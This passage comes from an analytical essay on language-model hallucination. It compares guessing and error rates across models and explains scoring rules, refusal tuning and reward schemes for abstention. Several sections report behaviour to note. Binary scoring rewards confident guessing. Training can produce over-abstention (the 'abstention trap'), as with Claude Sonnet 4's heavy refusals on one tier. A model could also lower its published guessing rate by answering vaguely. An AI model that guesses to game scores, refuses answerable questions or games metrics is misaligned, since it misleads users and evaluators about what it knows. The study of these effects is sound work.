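| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 27 |

Among open-weight models, the improvement is smaller but follows the same pattern. The two Llama models are the best evidence because they come from the same family and generation. The larger one makes a quarter as many entity errors and about half as many detail errors. Size is far from the only influence, since Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost equally large but have entity error rates of 27% and 55%.

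Models probably recall details less accurately than names because training text repeats details less often. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Li found that for well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were closer, at 30% and 26%.

Models can also get a fact wrong because they fail to recall it, even though they have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these errors from those about facts the model never stored. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in Gemma 3 1B to 23% in Gemma 3 27B, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. They accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. Adding parameters may do little to reduce recall failures.

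### Size and the guessing rate

Li also recorded what models do when they lack the answer, and found no consistent pattern by size. For the three hardest tiers, his text reports "hallucination rates" of 89–97% for small Gemma models and 3–28% for Claude models. He defines the rate as g, but his detailed results show that these two ranges are closer to W, the errors as a share of all questions. The 98–99% he reports for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is g. For GPT-5 mini and nano, at 3–4%, the two measures are nearly equal because these models get so few of the hard questions right.

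Every value in the next table is g, calculated from Li's results for each tier. They are approximate because he rounds those results and gives half credit for some answers.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, all tiers (%) | g, three hardest tiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 32 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 33 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 47 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71B | 57 | 16 |
| GPT-5 nano | undisclosed | 46 | 5 |
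| GPT-5 mini | undisclosed | 56 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | undisclosed | 67 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | undisclosed | 77 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | undisclosed | 70 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | undisclosed | 81 | 31 |

Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B are almost the same size and equally accurate, but on hard questions they can't answer, one nearly always abstains and the other nearly always guesses. Robertson and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model recognised 39% of the subjects, but Llama wrote a false description for about half of the rest and Gemma for 96%.

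Li calls the guessing rate a vendor's fingerprint. The Gemma and Llama figures fit that description, but OpenAI's rate fell from almost 100% with GPT-4.1 mini to about 5% with GPT-5 mini. The wording of the questions may also have lowered some rates. Li's questions about researchers, which make up over two fifths of the hardest tiers, include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person.

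A model that answers more questions correctly can also hallucinate far more. On the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 answers 50% of the questions correctly and 49% wrongly, while GPT-5 nano answers 2% correctly and 5% wrongly. If GPT-4.1 attempted the questions it can't answer correctly as rarely as GPT-5 nano does, its error rate would be about 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%, half that of GPT-5 nano.

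## How much of the gap is willingness to say "I don't know"?

Willingness to say "I don't know" explains the entire gap between the leading Google and Anthropic models of October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 makes almost four times as many errors on AA-Omniscience as Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it answers more questions correctly, so the gap can only come from guessing more often. Other pairs of models differ almost entirely in knowledge.

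### Splitting the gap in two

Carbon had an accuracy of 58% and a guessing rate of 11% in October, according to Artificial Analysis. Its overall error rate is therefore 0.42 × 0.11, or 4.6%. Opus 5.5 had a Net Score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50%. Since the Net Score is C − W, and W = (1 − C) × g, its accuracy must be

C = (Net Score + g) / (1 + g) = (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50 = 65.3%

which leaves W at 17.3%. Rounding in the published figures can move either result by at most half a point. The same formula gives 58.6% for Carbon and 48.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, close to their published accuracies of 58% and 48%.

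If Opus 5.5 kept its accuracy but guessed as rarely as Carbon, its error rate would be 0.347 × 0.11, or 3.8%, which is below Carbon's. By this reckoning, guessing adds 13.5 points to Opus's error rate and its greater knowledge takes off 0.8. One could also start from Carbon and give it Opus's guessing rate, which would raise its error rate to 21%. Guessing then adds 16.4 points and knowledge takes off 3.7. Neither order is more correct than the other, so it is reasonable to average them:

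- Part due to guessing = difference in g × average of the two values of (1 − C)
- Part due to knowledge = difference in (1 − C) × average of the two values of g

The table applies this to three pairs. The first two use results on version 1.1 of the test, and the third uses the March 2026 leaderboard. All figures are percentage points, and the second row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.

| Model with more errors | Compared with | Extra errors | From guessing | From knowledge |
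|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | +13 | +15 | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | +7 | +15 | −7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | +10 | +1 | +9 |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 guessed at nearly the same rate, so DeepSeek's model made more errors mainly because it had fewer of the answers.

Opus 5.5 gives a definite answer to about 83% of the questions and Carbon to about 63%. Opus therefore gives 20 more answers per 100 questions, of which about 7 are right and 13 wrong. These figures don't prove what caused the gap. Two models with the same knowledge could produce them if one held back more and 37% of the other's extra answers were right. Blind guesses are right far less often than that, as o4-mini's extra attempts on SimpleQA were. But a model choosing between two half-remembered names might well be right 37% of the time, in which case Opus's lead in accuracy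 would also come from its readiness to answer. Telling Carbon to answer every question and counting the additional right answers would test this.

The abstention rate also depends on how precisely a model answers, not just on its willingness to abstain. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the older version of the test, got 67.2% right and had a guessing rate of 72.6%. It must therefore have got 23.8% wrong. The remaining 2.4% that it attempted must be answers that were accurate but too imprecise, which count alongside abstentions in the denominator of g. They make up over a quarter of the questions that Fable got neither right nor wrong. A model could in principle lower its published guessing rate by answering more vaguely.

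Models from the same vendor also differ in their willingness to say "I don't know". Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic sold alongside Fable 5.1, attempted 87.8% of the questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* put its guessing rate at 50%. That was higher than its predecessor's, because Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, but still 23 points below Fable 5.1's.

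### Why pretraining produces errors

Pretraining text doesn't mark which statements are false, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would help a model detect a false one. Kalai and colleagues point out that large models therefore still make errors about such facts, though they rarely misspell words.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on those errors. Their proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. In more text of the same kind, about 20% of the mentions will give a birthday the model has never seen.

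A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right. For text of this kind, it has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person has one true date and 364 false ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements, and about a fifth of the birthdays the model writes will be false. The bound subtracts an allowance for miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model can have a lower error rate, for example by repeating only birthdays in its training data.

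Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and may abstain. They compare generating a statement with the easier-looking task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if one checks whether it gives the statement a high enough probability. A model that rarely generated false statements would therefore also be a good classifier. So where no classifier can separate true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of strangers, the model must also make errors when it writes. The rate of these errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms.

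These results apply to every vendor's pretrained models, so they can't explain why Opus 5.5 guesses on 50% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and Carbon on 11%. Kalai and colleagues stress that the results don't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can abstain. Whether it does depends on what later training rewards.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

The 2025 paper suggests stating in the question how confident a model needs to be to answer. For a threshold of t, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. This is the penalty rule that Wei and colleagues discuss, with the penalty calculated from the threshold. If a wrong answer loses no points, the threshold is zero and guessing always raises the expected score.

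Most tests that developers use to compare models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few more hallucination tests would help, since hundreds of accuracy tests would still reward guessing. They want the main tests to change their scoring instead.

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives ten points for accuracy and five for a low guessing rate. A model that abstained from every question would earn five points, as many as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

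The weights have an odd consequence for strong models. For a model that already has accuracy C and guessing rate g, one more answer raises the combined score only if its chance of being right exceeds

1 / (2 × (1 − C) + 1 − g)

That threshold is 58% for Carbon, 84% for Opus 5.5 and above 100% for Claude Fable 5.2, which means Fable can lose points by answering correctly. Fable gets about 2,370 of the 3,000 questions right and 360 wrong, and doesn't give a definite answer to the other 270. If it answered 30 of those 270 correctly, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which would add 0.1 points to its score. But its 360 errors would then be out of 600 missed questions instead of 630, so its guessing rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points. The net loss is tiny, and Fable would still gain by turning wrong answers into right ones. Even so, a developer who trained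 a strong model to maximise this score would make it more cautious than a t of 50% would require.

### Refusal tuning

Developers can also teach a model directly when to abstain, but the right training examples depend on the model. "I don't know" is a good answer to an obscure question only if the model lacks the fact, so refusal tuning begins by testing which questions the model can answer.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an early version. The researchers asked a model the questions in a training set and compared its answers with the reference answers. Where these matched, they added a statement that the model was sure, and where they didn't, a statement that it was unsure. They then trained the model on the result. Meta described a fuller procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

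1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times without the passage.
3. Have Llama 3 grade the answers against the passage, both for correctness and for how informative they are.
4. Where the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, and train the model on that.

The questions come from the pretraining data, so the model has at least seen every fact in them during training. Meta said it aimed to teach the model to know what it knows, not to add new facts.

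This may be why small Llama models abstain so much more than Gemma models of similar size on Bojie Li's knowledge test. The procedure's effects seem to vary, though, since the much larger Llama 3.1 405B guessed on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions it missed.

Someone still has to decide how often a model must be right to count as knowing an answer. If it answers a question correctly in three attempts out of ten, training it to abstain removes seven errors and three right answers, while training it to answer keeps both. The labels for what a model knows also describe it at one point in training, so they can be wrong after further training or for a different model trained on the same examples.

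### Rewarding abstention

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that earn a high reward. Several use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of responses to the same question and a grader gives each a reward. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

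*TruthRL* (2025) compares two reward schemes. The usual one is binary, giving a right answer a high reward and everything else the same low one, and it teaches a model to guess. If a group of responses contains only a wrong answer and an abstention, both score the average, so the model learns nothing from them. If the group contains a right answer and an abstention, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. Training can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely, and in the experiments it quickly fell to almost nothing.

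The ternary scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of two responses, an abstention scores above the average (−0.5) if the other response is wrong and below the average (0.5) if it is right. So the model learns to abstain on questions where its attempts fail, and to answer where some of them succeed. Models trained this way kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. *TIAR* (2026) reports that ternary rewards reduced hallucination by 19.1%.

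This is the best evidence for the claim that the way models are scored leads them to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue for it from incentives, but here, changing only the reward during training changed the model's tendency to guess.

The ternary reward can also make a model abstain too often. Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong every time, so most of the groups from which it learns about abstaining contain only wrong answers and abstentions. *KARL* (2026) reports that models then fall into an "abstention trap", in which they abstain so much that they stop making the attempts they could learn from, and their accuracy stalls or falls.

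Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't fix this, because GRPO usually divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of a group abstains and half is wrong. The abstentions end up at +1 and the wrong answers at −1, whether the original rewards were 0 and −1 or −0.99 and −1. In such a group, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer has the same effect.

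Some methods therefore let the reward vary with the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for search agents, which look things up before they answer. It estimates the agent's chance of success on each question and scales it by a "courage" factor. The basic reward for refusing is one minus the result. If the scaled chance is 80%, refusing earns 0.2 and answering has an expected reward of 0.8. If it is 10%, refusing earns 0.9. To help avoid the abstention trap, the method stops the estimated chance from falling below a small floor, such as 5%, and lowers the reward for refusing when the agent's behaviour across a batch of questions begins to collapse. Search agents can find facts they never learned, so the method may not work as well on closed-book questions.

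*TIAR* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user set the threshold for answering. The user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and an abstention scores 2t − 1. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer −1, answering with a chance q of being right has an expected score of 2q − 1, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when q is above t. This is the same threshold as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. A model trained this way would have no single guessing rate, because the rate would depend on the t in the prompt.

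A model can also state its confidence instead of abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) trained models to give each answer with a probability that it is right. The training rewarded correct answers and subtracted the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% minimises the expected penalty, and overstating confidence increases it. A user can then decide which answers to ignore based on the stated probability.

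The loss of accuracy from these methods depends on the size of the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, especially in the larger models. Training models on examples of abstention before the reinforcement learning could help them recognise when to abstain, but only if done carefully.

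A vendor that uses such a method can make its models guess much more or less often by changing one number. This would fit the abrupt changes between releases, such as the fall when Xiaomi updated MiMo-V2-Flash, but vendors mostly publish their aims and results. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI prefers an expression of uncertainty to a confident answer that may be wrong. The company's 2025 article on hallucination reports gpt-5-thinking-mini's high abstention rate on SimpleQA without describing the training that led to it. The same aim applied to gpt-5-thinking, but that model seldom abstained.

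Statements about "refusals" in safety documents are easy to mistake for statements about how often a model says "I don't know." The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests, meaning that it rarely declined them as harmful. A model can be very willing to help with such requests and still abstain on facts it doesn't know, or it can refuse many of them and still guess at facts.

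### How a model holds back

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal of whether it can answer correctly. Researchers have found one such signal, which responds mainly to whether the name in the question is familiar.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Some features were active when the prompt contained the name of a real film, city, song or basketball player that the model recognized, and others when it didn't recognize the name. The researchers could artificially change these features to make the chat model refuse questions about people it recognized, or invent facts about people who didn't exist.

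The features were already present in the base model, before the training that turned it into a chatbot. Pretraining alone therefore seems to produce the signal, and post-training connects it to refusal. If other models work the same way, two vendors' models could start with equally good signals and still guess at very different rates.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but answers that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin,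 the model answered that he plays chess.

The mechanism fails when the model knows a name but not the fact in question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. When they weakened the "known answer" features, Haiku became more likely to decline to answer.

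This helps to explain why the commercial flagships in KGHaluBench recognised subjects more reliably than they gave correct details about them. A signal for familiar names gives a model some protection against inventing a person, but less against inventing a fact about a famous one. Greater knowledge can even make it harder for a model to abstain at the right time. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model with no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

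Both studies examined small or older models. They also changed features artificially, which shows that the features can control refusal but not how many hallucinations in ordinary use come from the features misfiring.

### What caution costs

A model that becomes more cautious can look as if it has forgotten things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports an accuracy of 72.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 51.1% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. On one of the test's seven tiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%.

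On the line Li fitted to open-weight models, a drop of 21.5 points corresponds to a model about 22 times smaller. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but it is unlikely to have shrunk Sonnet that much between two generations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was later back at 70%. More refusals are the likelier explanation, but they can't all have come from that one tier. Overall accuracy is the average of seven tiers, so 70 more refusals per 100 questions in one tier can lower it by at most 10 points.

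Sonnet 4's refusals don't show how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge it kept, because a refusal looks the same whether the model would otherwise have given a right answer, a wrong one or none at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had probably got some of the refused questions wrong. Sonnet 4 may also have lost some facts, since Li cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models retained facts less well after successive stages of fine-tuning. Li treats the scores of heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds on their knowledge, and estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points. Measuring the hidden part for Sonnet 4 would require pressing it for its best guess on each question it refused and grading the results.

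The trade was probably a poor one if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, as in the Net Score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't answer 27.4% of the questions correctly, so its error rate was at most 27.4%. To make up for 21.5 points of lost accuracy, Sonnet 4 would have had to avoid more than three quarters of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors. If a wrong answer does three or four times as much harm as a right one does good, a much smaller reduction in errors would have been enough.

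### Errors on facts that a model knows

Models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. The discussion so far has counted these errors as gaps in knowledge, which a model can either admit or cover with a guess. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined these errors in three open-weight models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers took short questions from two standard collections, such as what the national animal of Greenland is, and asked a model each one directly several times. If the model consistently answered correctly, they counted the fact as known. They then asked for the same fact in differently worded prompts. These prompts contained no tricks or pressure, but some still led the model to answer incorrectly.

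To check that the models had stored the facts, the researchers used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering can bring out a stored fact but can't supply a missing one. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on known facts and under 8% of those on unknown facts, so the two groups do differ, although most errors in both remained.

Having the model abstain when its confidence is low misses some of these errors. In cases that Simhi and colleagues call "certainty misalignment", the model knows the fact but is confident in a wrong answer. These cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors and occurred in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. Existing methods for reducing hallucination performed disproportionately badly on them, even when their average results were good. A detector that the researchers trained specifically for these cases did only 1–5% better.

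Refusal tuning would miss them as well. It labels a fact as known when the model answers correctly in repeated sampling, so it trains the model to answer questions that it gets wrong when they are worded differently.

The three models also got different facts wrong, even among facts that all three knew. Some of the difference in knowledge that a closed-book test records between vendors may therefore be a difference in how their models react to the test's wording. The models in *HACK* are small by current standards, and the researchers chose wordings to provoke errors, so their percentages are a poor guide to how common the problem is in normal use. But it probably persists in larger models, since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* traced most of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall. The split in this section counts all of those recall failures as missing knowledge followed by a guess.

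## Do vendors' small models hallucinate more than their large ones?

Small models recall fewer facts than their vendors' larger ones, and a larger share of the answers they give is usually wrong. But some abstain so much more often that they make fewer errors overall. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer wrong answers than the flagships of their generation, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave more than twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

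### Which small models are distilled

People often assume that a vendor distills its small model from its large one, and several developers have confirmed this for particular models. The table draws on Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 (2024), Gemini 2.5 (2025) and Gemma 3 (2025), Meta's announcement of Llama 3.2 (2024), NVIDIA's reports on Llama-Nemotron and Nemotron Nano 2 (2025), and DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025). Pruning means removing weights or whole layers from a trained model.

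| Small model | Method | Teacher or parent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Distillation | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller | Probability distillation | Not named |
| Gemma 3 | Probability distillation | Not named |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Pruning, then probability distillation | Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B; taught by Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | Pruning, then distillation | NVIDIA's own 12B model |
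| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | Pruning, then distillation | Llama 3.3 70B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B to 70B | Text distillation | DeepSeek-R1 |

DeepSeek's distilled models are unusual because the company made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. These models had already learned most of their facts in Alibaba's or Meta's pretraining, so a gap between two of them on a factual test may have little to do with R1.

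Google probably distilled its later Flash models too, but its reports on Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 can't establish that. OpenAI and Anthropic appear not to have said whether they distil GPT mini and nano or Claude Haiku. OpenAI sorts its current models by price and ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the price of a million input tokens as $10 for GPT-6 Astra, $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna. Schenck (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang*, puts the newer Terra at roughly half Sol's price. A low price suggests that a model is cheap to run, but we can't infer from it how OpenAI trained the model, or even how many parameters it has.

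A vendor's small model is not necessarily distilled from a larger one, because vendors can also pretrain small models from scratch, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model may still contribute during post-training, when Meta used its 405B flagship to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

### Siblings on one test

The next table compares sibling models on the original AA-Omniscience questions. The accuracies and guessing rates come from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard and are for the highest effort setting listed for each model. The other two columns are calculated from those two. The GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models date from 2025, but they are the latest generations from those vendors with three sizes on that leaderboard. All figures are percentages.

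| Model | Correct (C) | Wrong (W) | g | Wrong among answers given, W / (C + W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 91 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 42 | 92 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 50 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36 | 52 | 82 | 59 |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 49 | 82 | 55 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 41 | 54 | 63 |
| GPT-5 nano | 18 | 46 | 56 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 32 | 60 | 42 |
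| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32 | 32 | 47 | 50 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17 | 22 | 26 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 33 | 61 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 28 | 46 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 31 | 61 | 89 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 25 | 64 | 85 | 72 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 20 | 67 | 84 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21 | 63 | 80 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15 | 70 | 82 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1 | 36 | 37 | 97 |

Smaller models are less accurate than larger ones in every family except Qwen, where the 27B model beats the 35B model by half a point. The 35B model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. The last column rises almost as consistently as models get smaller, so an answer from a small model deserves less trust than one from a larger model in the same family, even if the small model has the lower guessing rate. The closest to an exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers are as reliable as those of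 Claude Opus 4.6.

The guessing rate follows no such pattern. It falls with size in the Claude families, rises steeply from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Flash-Lite, and hardly changes between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash. Splitting the gaps in overall errors into parts due to knowledge and guessing, as in the comparison of Opus 5.5 with Carbon, makes the contrast clearer. Figures are in percentage points, and rounding puts the first row off by one.

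| Small model | Compared with | Extra errors | From knowledge | From guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +30 | +12 | +17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 397B | +9 | +14 | −5 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | −8 | +11 | −19 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Opus 4.5 | −11 | +12 | −23 |

Weaker knowledge makes the small model hallucinate 11 to 14 points more in all four pairs, even though the vendors differ and most of the model sizes are secret. Differences in guessing change the gap by anywhere from −23 to +17 points, depending on how each vendor trained its models. The four knowledge figures are similar partly by luck, because the pairs span different ranges of size. For Gemini 3 Flash, which answers nearly as many questions as Gemini 3 Pro, weaker knowledge adds only about 2 points.

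Which model in a pair makes more errors can depend on the reasoning effort setting. GPT-5 mini makes fewer errors than GPT-5 at high effort and far fewer at medium effort (33% against 49%). At minimal effort it makes more (72% against 62%), because it then guesses on 88% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A company that chose GPT-5 mini because it guesses less would find it guessing much more often after lowering the effort to save money.

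Gemini 2.5 Flash is a useful check on the idea that distillation itself fixes the guessing rate, since Google says it distilled this model. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same rate of 88%, which might suggest that the student had copied its teacher's habits. But the March leaderboard has four results for Flash:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | C (%) | g (%) |
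|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | 25 | 71 |
| Original, no reasoning | 27 | 93 |
| September 2025 update, with reasoning | 29 | 89 |
| September 2025 update, no reasoning | 27 | 88 |

With reasoning, the original version of Flash guessed much less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two had the same overall error rate, 53%, although Flash answered far fewer questions correctly. After the September update, the rate with reasoning rose by 18 points. Later training or a change of setting could override what Flash learned from its teacher model.

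OpenAI's cheaper models changed just as quickly in late 2026, when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the new model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 8 points higher than its predecessor's, and its guessing rate was 54%, down from 60%. If GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, the overall error rate must have fallen by 7 or 8 points. That brought it close to the error rate of GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much.

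The effect of size is harder to isolate for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship that autumn, because Artificial Analysis compared it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from an earlier generation. Any gap between them reflects several months of progress as well as size.

### What a very low guessing rate is worth

Some of the lowest guessing rates on AA-Omniscience belong to small models. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate when the benchmark launched in November 2025. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about a billion parameters developed by the Chinese lab OpenBMB.

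These results do not by themselves show that small models can be more honest than large ones, because a model that abstained from every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

Models of MiniCPM5-1B's size answer very few of these questions correctly. On the March leaderboard, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B, Granite 4.0 1B and Qwen3 0.6B attempted most of the questions, but their accuracies were all between 4% and 7%. A reasonable guess for MiniCPM5-1B is therefore 5% or less. The table shows the expected results per hundred questions, with the third row assuming 5% accuracy.

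| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 32 | 22 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17 | 22 | 61 |
| A model with C = 5% and g = 1% | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At a guessing rate of 1%, about five in six of a model's answers are right if its accuracy is 5%, but only half are right if its accuracy is 1%. A user therefore can't tell from the guessing rate whether to believe the model on the rare occasions when it answers.

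Haiku's score is easier to judge because its accuracy is known. It makes a third fewer errors than Opus 4.5 but also gives fewer than half as many right answers, and more of its answers are wrong than right. Suppose a wrong answer does p times as much harm as a right one does good. Haiku beats Opus 4.5 when

17.4 − 21.7p > 45.7 − 32.5p

which means when p is above about 2.6. But at that value both sides are far below zero, so someone who fears errors that much would do better to ask neither model. On questions this hard, there is no value of p at which Haiku alone is the best choice. Easier questions could change this, since Haiku would then have more right answers to set against its errors.

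The case for Haiku is stronger when something else handles the questions it doesn't answer. If a system sent every unanswered question to a search tool that always found the answer, it would get 68 of 100 questions right with Opus 4.5 as the first step and 78 with Haiku. It would get 99 with the 5% model, but the search tool would answer nearly all of those and would get all 100 right on its own. Real search tools make mistakes and cost money, which narrows these gaps.

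Small models aren't consistently better at abstaining, either. By April 2026, Jackson and colleagues' three lowest hallucination rates belonged to two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20 and to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, none of which is its vendor's smallest model. Many tiny models rarely abstain. On the March leaderboard, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 99% and Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking had a rate of 97%.

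The smallest models can also have a low hallucination rate without being good at judging when to abstain. Qwen3.5 0.8B guessed on 37% of the questions it failed to answer correctly and Gemma 3 270M on 32%, well below the rates for larger models in the same families. But about 97% of the answers each model gave were wrong. A model that abstained because it lacked the knowledge should be right more often when it does answer. These two may often fail to produce a definite answer, which a judge model could record as an abstention.

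MiniCPM5-1B wasn't among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1 of the test in December 2026, so either Artificial Analysis hasn't run it on the new questions or its rate there is at least 8%. The larger MiniCPM5-15B had a Net Score of −2, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B, which has almost twice as many parameters, scored −6. The article fairly calls knowledge a relative strength of MiniCPM5-15B, but a score of −2 still means it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

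### Storing weights with fewer bits

A developer or user can also reduce the memory an existing model needs, without training a new one, by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits.

Storing weights in fewer bits introduces error because the weights have to be rounded. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the weights in some part of the model range from −1 to 1 and the 16 values are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are 0.133 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the largest error is about 0.004.

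These small errors add noise to the model's probabilities, which changes the answer only if a different token becomes the most probable. If a fact appeared thousands of times in the training data, the right token probably has a large enough lead to withstand the noise. For the founding year of an obscure town, the right year may be only slightly more probable than nearby years. Many quantisation methods also use a sample of text to decide which errors to correct, and a short sample contains few rare facts, so these methods do little to protect them.

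Measurements before and after quantisation mostly find small losses. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtic and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format lost essentially nothing, another lost 1–3%, and storing only the weights in 4 bits did about as well as the second. But they used general tests of ability, in which rare facts play a small part. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) measured factual recall directly and found that quantisation usually reduced it, more so in the smaller models of a family, though the losses were modest and a few quantised models recalled slightly more than the originals.

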